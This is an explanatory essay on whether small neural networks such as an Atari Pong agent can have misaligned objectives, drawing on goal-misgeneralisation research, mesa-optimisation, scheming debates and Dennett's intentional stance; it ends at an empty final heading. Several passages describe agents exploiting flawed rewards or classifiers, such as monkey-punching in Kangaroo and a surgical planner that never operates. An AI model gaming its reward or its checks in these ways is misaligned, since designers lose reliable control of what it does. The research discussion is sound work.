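# Whether it is meaningful to ascribe objectives to low-capability neural networks

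## What a small network learns and what "objective" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that adjusts them until the function does some task well. AI safety researchers often say that a trained network has learned an *objective*, and they call that objective misaligned when it differs from what the designers wanted. They say this of large systems that make plans, but also of networks that can do only one small thing, such as cross a maze or play a single video game. Critics object that a small network of this kind is a collection of heuristics (rules that link a feature of the situation directly to an action, without comparing outcomes) and has no objective that could be aligned or misaligned.

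### A network that plays Pong

Pong, the early Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient example. Two paddles slide up and down on opposite sides of the screen and knock a ball between them. A player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, and the first to 21 wins.

The standard network for Atari games takes in the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for the rest of the network, in which three layers of small filters pick out local patterns, a layer of 512 units combines them, and a last layer outputs one number for each available action. The network's adjustable numbers are its *parameters*. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015) counts 1,693,362 parameters for a game with 18 actions. Pong has six actions, so its network has slightly fewer. With its parameters fixed, the network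 is a *policy*, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does.

At the start the parameters are random and so is the play. The game supplies a *reward*, +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. Training turns the record of play into a *loss*, a number meant to measure how badly the network does on the training data, and drives that number down by *gradient descent*. For each parameter, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the procedure moves every parameter a little way in that direction:

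$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The network then plays more, and the procedure repeats over millions of frames.

In one common family of methods, policy gradients, the loss for a batch of play is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\text{mean}\big[\,w \cdot \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $w$ is the total reward of the episode in which the action occurred. Lowering $L$ makes the actions from well-rewarded episodes more probable. In OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page of teaching code, the company cautions that this is not a loss function in the usual sense. The batch comes from the current policy's own play, so the number can fall without any gain in points. Deep Q-learning, another family,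 trains the network to predict future reward, and its loss is the squared error of those predictions, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Neither formula has a term for the ball, the paddles or winning.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks of this design on Pong for 20 million frames, using a refined policy-gradient method. The networks won by an average of 16.4 points in the current version of the game software and 20.9 in an older one. Human players average 14.6 and random play −20.7. Then the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, which went on playing unseen, and the networks' scores fell to the level of random play. The game's program, it turned out, moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so that over 100,000 frames the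 heights of the two correlated at 99.6%. The networks had apparently learned to place their own paddle by the opponent's. (The evidence about the networks is indirect. A second kind of agent, whose decisions the researchers could read off a decision tree, relied openly on the distance between the paddles and failed in the same way.)

Hiding the paddle is an example of a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later.

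### Few parameters, a narrow task, poor performance

"Low-capability" can refer to any of these, and they do not have to occur together.

The Pong network is small compared with language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, but even much smaller networks can play well. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) describes networks that reached competitive scores on a set of ten Atari games with up to a hundred times fewer neurons than the usual designs. The networks could be this small because a separate encoder processed the images, so they only had to choose actions.

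It is also narrow. The same design exceeded human level on 29 of 49 Atari games, but only with parameters trained from scratch for each game. Even "can play Pong" may overstate what such a network can do. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly making them easier, for example by stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game. People who had practised on the originals did better on 13 of the altered games, while the trained agents' scores dropped severely on most of them.

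The Pong network performs its task well in its training environment, despite its small size. Networks of any size can perform poorly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the computer first asks the user for the values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" before it answered. Every network also performs poorly early in training, however good it becomes.

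Arguments about one of these properties often get applied to another. For example, the argument that a network has too few parameters to hold a planning procedure is about size, so it gives no reason to deny objectives to a huge network that plays badly. If the argument is instead that an agent's behaviour is too erratic to fit any goal, it concerns performance and doesn't apply to a network that beats the average human at Pong. The dispute is mainly about networks that are competent at one narrow task and usually have at most a few million parameters, so the term *low-capability network* is best kept for those.

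### The loss and three kinds of objective

The word "objective" is equally ambiguous. Engineers sometimes use it to mean the loss, but in arguments about misalignment it can have any of three other meanings.

| Term | What it refers to | In the Pong example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The number that training drives down | A formula over recorded moves and rewards |
| Intended objective | What the designers wanted the network to achieve | Return the ball and win points, with the opponent visible or not |
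| Behavioural objective | The objective that best explains what the network does, whatever happens inside it | In ordinary play, "win points" and "stay level with the other paddle" both fit |
| Internal objective | An objective represented inside the network and used there to select actions | Unknown, and possibly none |

Training uses the loss, but the finished network picks its moves without computing it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe this as the difference between a system's "purpose", which is what it is optimised to do, and its "goal", which is what it optimises for, if anything. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense.

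The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to do, and the reward may capture it badly. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on that floor and punch monkeys. The fault is in the reward, because the agents did what it favoured.

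To say that a network has an internal objective is to make a claim about its mechanism. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clear example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, of how actions change the state, and of reward. Before each move, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward along the way and refines its plan accordingly. Unlike PlaNet, the Pong network has no part designated for evaluating outcomes, but it might still hold something equivalent, spread through its parameters. Ngo and colleagues call the extent to which networks of this sort do so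 an important open question.

A behavioural objective demands much less, and the standard definition of *goal misgeneralisation* uses this kind of objective. A network misgeneralises in this sense when it acts competently after a distribution shift, but towards something other than the intended objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their best-known agent, trained on platform-game levels with a coin always at the far right, kept running right when the coin was somewhere else. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the network must be able to pursue the intended objective in the new setting, which they test by asking whether a little further tuning would make it do so. They state that their definition doesn't require an internal representation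 of a goal.

By these definitions, Delfosse and colleagues' description of the Pong case as goal misalignment is doubtful. An agent that cannot return the ball once its opponent disappears is not obviously competent at anything, and a capability failure would look the same.

### Why a low loss does not reveal the objective

Two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can do equally well on the training data but act differently on other inputs. Shah and colleagues note that which one training produces depends on the random starting point and on the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

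Researchers trained decision-tree agents to play Pong with the opponent included in their inputs, then removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained them. The original agents won by 17.2 points on average and the retrained ones by 17.5, but only the retrained agents could still play when the opponent was hidden.

Hubinger and colleagues give a cleaner hypothetical case. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, and would earn different rewards only if the doors were blue and other things were red. A network with neither objective could also earn that reward by storing a good turn for each kind of junction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) quantifies such a shift. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which the true goal and its proxy call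 for different behavior, and $\beta$ the share after deployment. The worrying case has $\alpha$ close to zero and $\beta$ close to one.

More varied training levels would help with the doors, but they would not establish whether the network has an internal objective. The loss depends only on the network's outputs. A lookup table and a planner that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same loss on any data, though only the planner would have an internal objective. Training data leave open what the network will do in new situations, and even a complete record of its behaviour would not show how the network produces it.

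*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested how small maze agents choose between objects when their training does not settle the choice. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach a single object of fixed colour and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each, and then put the agents in mazes with two objects. The agents' choices were orderly. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores on some of the pairs, and correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first-stage object also still had some influence on the rankings, even when the second stage no longer rewarded those features. This is decent evidence for a behavioural objective that the final training task would not have revealed. It is weaker evidence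 for an internal objective, since a simple rule such as "head for whatever looks most like a cross" would also produce a tidy ranking.

### The dispute

Some hold that a low-capability network may already have learned an objective, and that the objective may already be misaligned, while others hold that there is no such objective to assess. On the second view, a rule that keeps one paddle level with another can be reliable or unreliable, but calling it misaligned is a *category error*, because "misaligned" can be neither true nor false of such a rule. Part of the disagreement is about words, since it takes much less for a network to have a behavioural objective than an internal one. The rest is about which kind of objective should matter. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he prefers a mechanistic definition, because a behavioural one would not support the arguments he wants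 to make about what training is likely to produce. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points to a difficulty with looking only inside, which is that a mouse can be directed towards cheese without being aware of the whole goal, because the world around the mouse partly defines the goal.

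## The objection that small networks have only heuristics

Written out in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Only something that has an objective can have a misaligned one.
2. To have an objective, a system needs a certain internal organisation.
3. Small networks lack that organisation.
4. So small networks have no misaligned objectives, and to say that they do is a category error.

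Premise 1 hardly needs defending. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, treat misalignment as a property of goals. They define a goal as misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with aligned goals, which are goals that match widespread human preferences about how AI should behave. Without a goal, there is nothing to compare with those preferences.

Premise 2 is harder to assess because critics mean different things by organisation. Some mean internal search, some mean a goal that the network represents, and some mean behaviour that is coherent across situations. A network could have any one of these without the others.

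### Internal search

Hubinger and colleagues set the strictest requirement. They call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through parameter settings. A trained network that runs such a search itself is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the function it uses to score possibilities is its internal objective.

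On this definition, a system can produce reliable results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, among possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about plants, which they say aren't trying to achieve anything and "merely implement heuristics" that evolution selected.

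The objection is easy to accept for some tasks. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search algorithm. They thought most networks in 2019 were probably also collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it.

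They back this up with a small model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search for itself costs training $f(x)$ bits, and training spreads what is left over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

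$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. An extra bit of search is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than $N$ bits. With few situations, tuned heuristics are the better investment. With very many, the first term shrinks towards nothing and search wins. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it fits their contrast between tic-tac-toe and chess, where the best programs of the day had a hand-built tree search.

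That argument is about narrow tasks and gives no reason to think that small size prevents search. Some of their other reasoning suggests that small size could encourage it. Limited capacity pushes training towards compact policies, and a search procedure can be very compact. For one long and complicated maze, a general path-finding method may take less space to write down than the list of turns, so pressure for a short description could produce a searcher even if training contained only that maze. Limits on running time favour heuristics, because searching takes steps and a small network has few layers in which to carry them out. It is not obvious from a network's parameter count which pressure is stronger.

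It is also unclear how much search makes something an optimiser. If deep Q-learning produced the Pong network, the program picks the action with the largest of the network's six reward estimates. That is literally a search through six options for the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues evidently don't mean to count it, since they write that a network of this type would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, and would become a mesa-optimiser by doing so. But they concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser.

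Even a network that clearly performs search might not have an objective in the usual sense. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent pursuit of a goal, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay against the prediction that AIs will scheme, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that search isn't sufficient. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many surgical plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough candidates, they expect the system to settle on plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than find resourceful ways of avoiding lawsuits.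 Although this is only a thought experiment, it shows that "objective" can mean either a score inside the system or the outcome in the world that the score is supposed to track.

### A represented goal

Ngo and colleagues propose a looser test, which is whether a policy chooses its behaviour by predicting outcomes. A goal spread through the network can pass this test if it plays the same role as PlaNet's learned reward model. But if the Pong network has only a rule that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's, it has no goal in this sense, because the rule doesn't predict anything.

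In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe such a representation as steering a system's behaviour towards whatever makes the goal more likely, and as combining with other goals and new knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps, whereas a habit doesn't adjust to new knowledge in this way.

In Abel and Ho's example of combining goals, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning a route, it collects all three. A system that stores only routes can do no better than the averaged route. Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for a goal, but the Pong network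 scores poorly on them. Its parameters are fixed and it receives four frames at a time, so it has very little new knowledge for a goal to combine with.

Perhaps a network can have a goal without representing it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites work by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) on mice whose neurons tracked their progress through a task, and concludes that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a signal for progress towards something looks like at least a partial representation of it. Still, if animals can pursue a goal with only a partial representation, the lack of a full one in a small network would not show that the network has no goal.

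Ngo and colleagues don't support premise 3 either. They say they don't need to take a firm stance on how far existing networks represent goals internally, because their argument requires only that such goals become much more extensive over time.

### Coherence across situations

The third kind of organisation concerns how the parts combine. Belrose and Pope reject *goal realism*, the view that goals are the fundamental explanation for behaviour, which follows from them. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many "contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not describe collectively as a goal.

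Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and the little black dots in its surroundings are usually flies. The puzzle is whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. Either aim would feed it equally well, so natural selection can't have favoured one over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no inner goal precise enough to settle the question.

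This supports the objection less than it seems to, because Belrose and Pope are writing about AI in general, including advanced future systems. They also report that some form of reductionism is popular among naturalistic philosophers of mind. If being made of heuristics ruled out objectives, it would rule them out for large networks too, and quite possibly for frogs and people. Belrose and Pope still think that talk of goals can usefully describe an AI that has learned from examples of goal-pursuing behaviour.

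To single out small networks, a critic has to add that their heuristics are too few or too disconnected to amount to anything. In forum discussions of the essay, some people make the point with an extreme case, a network with five parameters, which they say has no room for goal-directedness. If that means room for a search or a model of the world, they are surely right. Coherent behaviour needs much less room. Consider a rule for Pong with only three adjustable numbers:

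$$\text{move up if } a \cdot (\text{ball height}) - b \cdot (\text{paddle height}) + c > 0, \text{ otherwise move down}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the paddle moves toward the ball's height from any starting position, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. In any case, a limit that applies at five parameters is weak evidence about a network with more than a million.

Coherence lets us use a goal to predict behavior in new situations. Suppose nobody has ever seen a certain chess program promote a pawn to a knight, which is legal but rarely wise. A list of the program's past habits gives no reason to expect the move. Describing the program as trying to win does give us a reason to expect it in the unusual position where a knight is the best choice. If the program then makes the move, the goal description has helped us predict behavior that we could not have predicted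 from the list.

### Whether the mistake is one of category

If a critic settles on one of these requirements and shows that some network fails it, it follows that the network has no objective. The critic would need a further argument to show that talk of the network's objective is a category error.

Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". One of his examples was "Saturday is in bed", which is a mistake because Saturday isn't the sort of thing that could be in bed or out of it. In *The Concept of Mind*, he brought the same charge against dualism, the view that the mind is something separate from the body. If he was right, philosophers did not have to solve the mind-body problem, because exposing the mistake would dissolve it. Critics of misalignment talk similarly hope that people will stop asking whether a small network's objective is the right one once they see what the network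 is.

"This network has an objective" could be false without being a category mistake, just as "two is odd" is. Category mistakes are hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* says that a typical dictionary defines them as assigning to a thing a quality that can "properly" belong only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", this definition wrongly counts "two is odd" as a category mistake, since only odd numbers are odd.

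A category mistake such as "the number two is green" sounds just as strange when negated, as in "the number two isn't green". "This network has no goal" doesn't sound strange, and the critics who say it expect to be understood. So if "this network has a goal" is wrong, it seems to be an ordinary false statement rather than a category mistake.

The word "misaligned", by contrast, presupposes an objective. If a network has no objective, "its objective is misaligned" and "its objective isn't misaligned" both sound wrong, just as "the king of France is bald" and "the king of France isn't bald" both sound wrong because France has no king. Some philosophers also explain category mistakes as failed presuppositions, so that "two is green" fails because it presupposes that the number two has a colour. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many sentences with a failed presupposition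 are not category mistakes. The sentence about the French king is an example, since France once had kings and whether it has one now is an empirical question. Whether a network has an objective seems to be an empirical question too.

A strong sense that it is nonsense to call a small network "misaligned" doesn't prove that it is. "The priest is pregnant" can sound like a category mistake to people who take it for granted that all priests are men, and unremarkable to people who don't. Similarly, "misaligned network" will sound like a category mistake to someone who already assumes that small networks have only rules. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with genuine category mistakes. The most popular view has been that they are meaningless, which W. V. Quine dismissed as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If the dissenters are right and such sentences are merely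 false, calling a claim a category error adds little to calling it wrong.

It helps, then, to separate three versions of the objection.

The **categorial** version holds that small networks are the wrong kind of thing to have objectives, but it is hard to say which kind that is. It can't be "neural network", because PlaNet consists of neural networks and clearly plans towards a goal. "Small neural network" isn't much better, since no particular number of parameters marks a change of category. "Bundle of heuristics" is more promising, but one has to investigate a given network to find out whether it is only that, so a critic who relies on this category has moved to a factual claim.

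The **empirical** version of the claim is that the small networks people actually train lack the required organisation. This may be true of one network and false of another, and it will depend on what organisation is required. The evidence for it has to come from tests in changed environments and from the heuristics that researchers have found inside actual networks. Failing to find a goal is weak evidence on its own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes an experiment with up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier given a network's parameters did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. The paper takes this to show that goals are not directly encoded in a network. But the networks had learned different tasks, so the experiment also shows that such a probe can easily miss a real difference.

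The **pragmatic** version of the objection is that ascribing an objective to a small network is pointless or misleading, whatever happens inside it, because a device description (a direct rule from inputs to outputs) predicts just as well and raises fewer false expectations. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about AI in general, that when researchers label something inside a system an "objective", readers start to imagine that the system wants things.

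*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a milder critic, who grants that it is useful to talk as if AI systems were agents but insists that they are really just mechanisms. The paper's reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom treating a system as a rational agent is justified when it helps to explain and predict what the system does. By that standard, usefulness is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. But the reply depends on accepting Dennett's standard and on the description being useful, which it may not be for a network whose whole play follows from a rule about the other paddle.

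### The wasp that could not stop checking

The digger wasp *Sphex* has long been a favourite example among cognitive scientists of behaviour that looks purposeful but is mere routine. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who popularised the story in 1963, wrote that on one occasion the wasp repeated this routine forty times. Dennett retold the story for decades, and the writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour.

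A small network that fails after a distribution shift can likewise seem to have only heuristics, because it appeared to pursue an objective only until one detail changed.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, checked the original sources and found that the wasps' behavior varied. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp, which did the same on her fifth try. Wooldridge reported only Fabre's result, although a 1931 popular biology book among his references gives both Fabre's and the Peckhams' in a single paragraph.

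Later studies also had mixed results. In the largest that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to 15 positions around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The repetition may also have a use. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to grip the prey on the way out, and Brockmann thought that going back in helps keep the prey from getting stuck.

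Other parts of the wasps' behaviour are much more flexible. A related species looks after several nests at once. When researchers changed the number of caterpillars in a nest, the wasp adjusted how much food she brought that day and the next.

Keijzer suggests that the story survived all this because it suits both sides of an old argument. Dualists can use it to separate instinct from mind, and materialists can use it to argue that people are machines too. He also thinks people stop seeing something as an agent once they can control what it does. In one experiment he cites, moving shapes that normally looked alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. Researchers who rearrange a network's environment at will are in a similar position.

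The rigidity is partly real, as Brockmann's twelve wasps show. But disturbing one step of a long routine in one way is a poor test of whether the rest of the behaviour serves an outcome, and the same is true of hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong. The Pong network is more rigid than the wasp in another respect. The wasps that escaped the loop did so after several repetitions, so something in them had changed. The network has fixed parameters and a memory of four frames, so whenever it is shown the same four frames it gives each action the same probability, however many times it has been shown them before.

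### Messy goals

Joe Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, part of a longer report on whether AIs will scheme, describes how a system could run on heuristics and still have goals. A system with *clean* goal-directedness has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing goals, so one could swap the goal without changing the engine. In a system with *messy* goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, with no sharp line between the system's goals, beliefs and capabilities.

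Carlsmith links messiness to being sphexish, treats both as matters of degree, and puts people in the middle. People can reason through an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. Someone who relies on heuristics can still be competent. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would fail in another market.

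This is a good answer to the categorial version. If people run largely on heuristics and still have goals, then being made of heuristics can't by itself put a network in a category to which goals don't apply. It also counts against any reading of premise 2 that requires a clean division between goal and engine. It is a much weaker answer to the empirical version, because showing that heuristics can add up to a goal doesn't show that a given small network's heuristics do. Carlsmith's subject is advanced AI, and he assumes from the start that the systems he discusses are goal-directed. His closest example to a narrow network is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. He thinks it is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, since it adapts to certain changes in ways that reliably lead to winning, but quite brittle otherwise.

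The answer to the pragmatic version of the objection holds only where the goal description predicts something. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who calls a model goal-directed but means only that it does well in training, and predicts nothing about what it will do elsewhere: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." Carlsmith takes this view seriously, and names confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of alignment could be misguided.

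The platform-game agent that ran past its coin shows how hard the pragmatic version can be to answer. When the coin is somewhere else, the description "it is trying to reach the right-hand end of the level" correctly predicts what the agent does, however complicated the mechanism. But "it moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way" also predicts this correctly, without mentioning a goal.

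## The intentional stance and the simplest systems it fits

The descriptions "it is trying to reach the right-hand end" and "it moves right and jumps" predict the same behaviour, so we cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Dennett judges a description by both how much it predicts and how much effort it takes to use, regardless of whether the system plans, searches or merely reacts.

### Three ways to predict a machine

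Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts with someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of physics to the machine's circuits and traces the signals until a move comes out, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics, assumes that every part works as designed, and predicts the move by working through the program's instructions. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when a part breaks, and then only the physical stance helps.

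By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could predict a program's move better by working out the most sensible move for someone trying to win. Dennett calls this strategy the *intentional stance*. He considers adopting it a practical choice, not right or wrong in itself, and notes that a player who chooses not to adopt it will keep losing to the machine.

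Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the method into steps.

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, that means every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs.

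Suppose a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. It ought to have true beliefs about where they are, and it ought to want to eat and stay alive, so an observer predicts that it will go for the cheese. The prediction requires no knowledge of mouse brains. If the mouse does something else, the observer first revises the beliefs and desires ascribed to it (perhaps it didn't see the cat) and gives up the assumption that it is rational only as a last resort.

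The same steps apply to the Pong network. It ought to know where the ball and paddles have been over the last four frames, and it ought to want points, so we predict that it will move its paddle to meet the ball. This prediction is mostly right in ordinary play, but it was badly wrong when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. The ball was still visible, so a rational player would have kept hitting it.

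Dennett's account of when the intentional stance should work explains this failure quite well. He expects it to work where there is reason to think the system is well designed and where the other stances are impractical. On an unfamiliar planet, evidence of natural selection would be reason enough, since the creatures there would respond suitably to the more common events in their surroundings. Training gives a similarly limited reason to expect a network to behave rationally. It supports that expectation in situations like those in training, but gives little support in situations that never came up.

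### When a pattern is real

In *True Believers*, Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but he thinks how well it would work is an objective fact.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real using small pictures of 900 black or white dots. Each began as five black bars on a white background, and then a program flipped some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending "five bars, with these exceptions" usually takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

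He gives no formula, but information theory supplies one. If a share $p$ of the dots breaks the rule, the most efficient description needs about

$$\text{length of the rule} + 900\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With 1% of the dots wrong, the exceptions cost about 73 bits. With 25% wrong they cost about 730, so the bars still save something. At 50% they cost the full 900 and the pattern has gone. A goal can likewise be a real pattern in behaviour that often departs from it. (Martínez and a co-author have since restated the test using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.)

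Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple rule and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. If both bet on the next dot and allow for their error rates, both get rich. Dennett thinks the same can happen when two people interpret someone's beliefs and desires. They may disagree about important cases, each may win some of the bets, and there may be no further fact about which interpretation is true.

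### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

| System | Mechanical description | Goal-based description | Which predicts more for its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | It stays put unless something moves it | It wants to be here and believes that it is | Mechanical |
| Thermostat | Heat on below one temperature, off above another | It wants the room at the set temperature | About equal |
| Go network without search | Some four million weights | The rules of Go, and "it is trying to win" | Goal-based, unless someone finds a shorter mechanical one |

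Dennett's equivalent of the stone is the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit. The goal-based description of a stone is also less accurate. If someone carries the stone a metre away, it doesn't come back, so anyone describing it this way has to invent a new desire for the new place.

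In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) prefers whichever account uses the fewest beliefs to explain what a system does. A stone does nothing, so he ascribes no beliefs to it. He ascribes three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

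The philosopher John Searle ridiculed McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers. His objection misses most of what McCarthy meant. McCarthy admits that the example is partly a provocation and that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He also does not think that a thermostat grasps the concept of cold, and writes that the words belong to our language, not to the thermostat.

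Still, the goal-based description is a little useful. It covers all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways, and it can help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

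Dennett warns that a thermostat's goal concerns heat only because of how the device is wired. If it were connected to a different sensor and switch, the same device would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it several ways of detecting cold and several ways of dealing with it, it would become harder to put to another use, and Dennett would be readier to say that it had beliefs about heat. The Pong network is near the simple thermostat's end of this scale. It has one kind of input and six actions, and nothing in it depends on the moving square on the screen representing a ball.

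The goal-based description saves much more with Go. A policy network for Go takes in a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined such a network with a search through future moves, but DeepMind reported in 2016 that the network alone won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

By a rough calculation, four million weights at 32 bits each take up 128 million bits, while a page with the rules of Go takes up a few thousand. If a position has 250 legal moves, specifying one takes about 8 bits. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out ninety percent of the legal moves. If the same is true of Go, 25 candidates remain, and specifying the actual move takes 3.3 fewer bits. That saves about 330 bits over the hundred or so moves that the network makes in a game, so the total saving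 matches the length of the page after ten or twenty games. The weights predict every move exactly and save all 8 bits each time, but it would take about 160,000 games for that saving to match their size.

The calculation overstates the advantage of describing the system by its goal, because it counts the length of the description but not the work of using it. To get from "it is trying to win" to a list of 25 good moves, the observer has to be able to find good moves in Go, so the description can be short partly because the observer already has that skill.

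The goal-based description also leads to some wrong predictions. A player who wants to win will work through a long forced sequence before starting it, whereas a network that only reacts may blunder into it. Predicting that blunder requires returning to the design stance. McCarthy made a related criticism that Dennett had been too generous to chess programs. In McCarthy's view, their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and they had almost no general beliefs about chess. It may likewise be reasonable to ascribe a goal to a Go network but very few beliefs.

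### What this means for small networks

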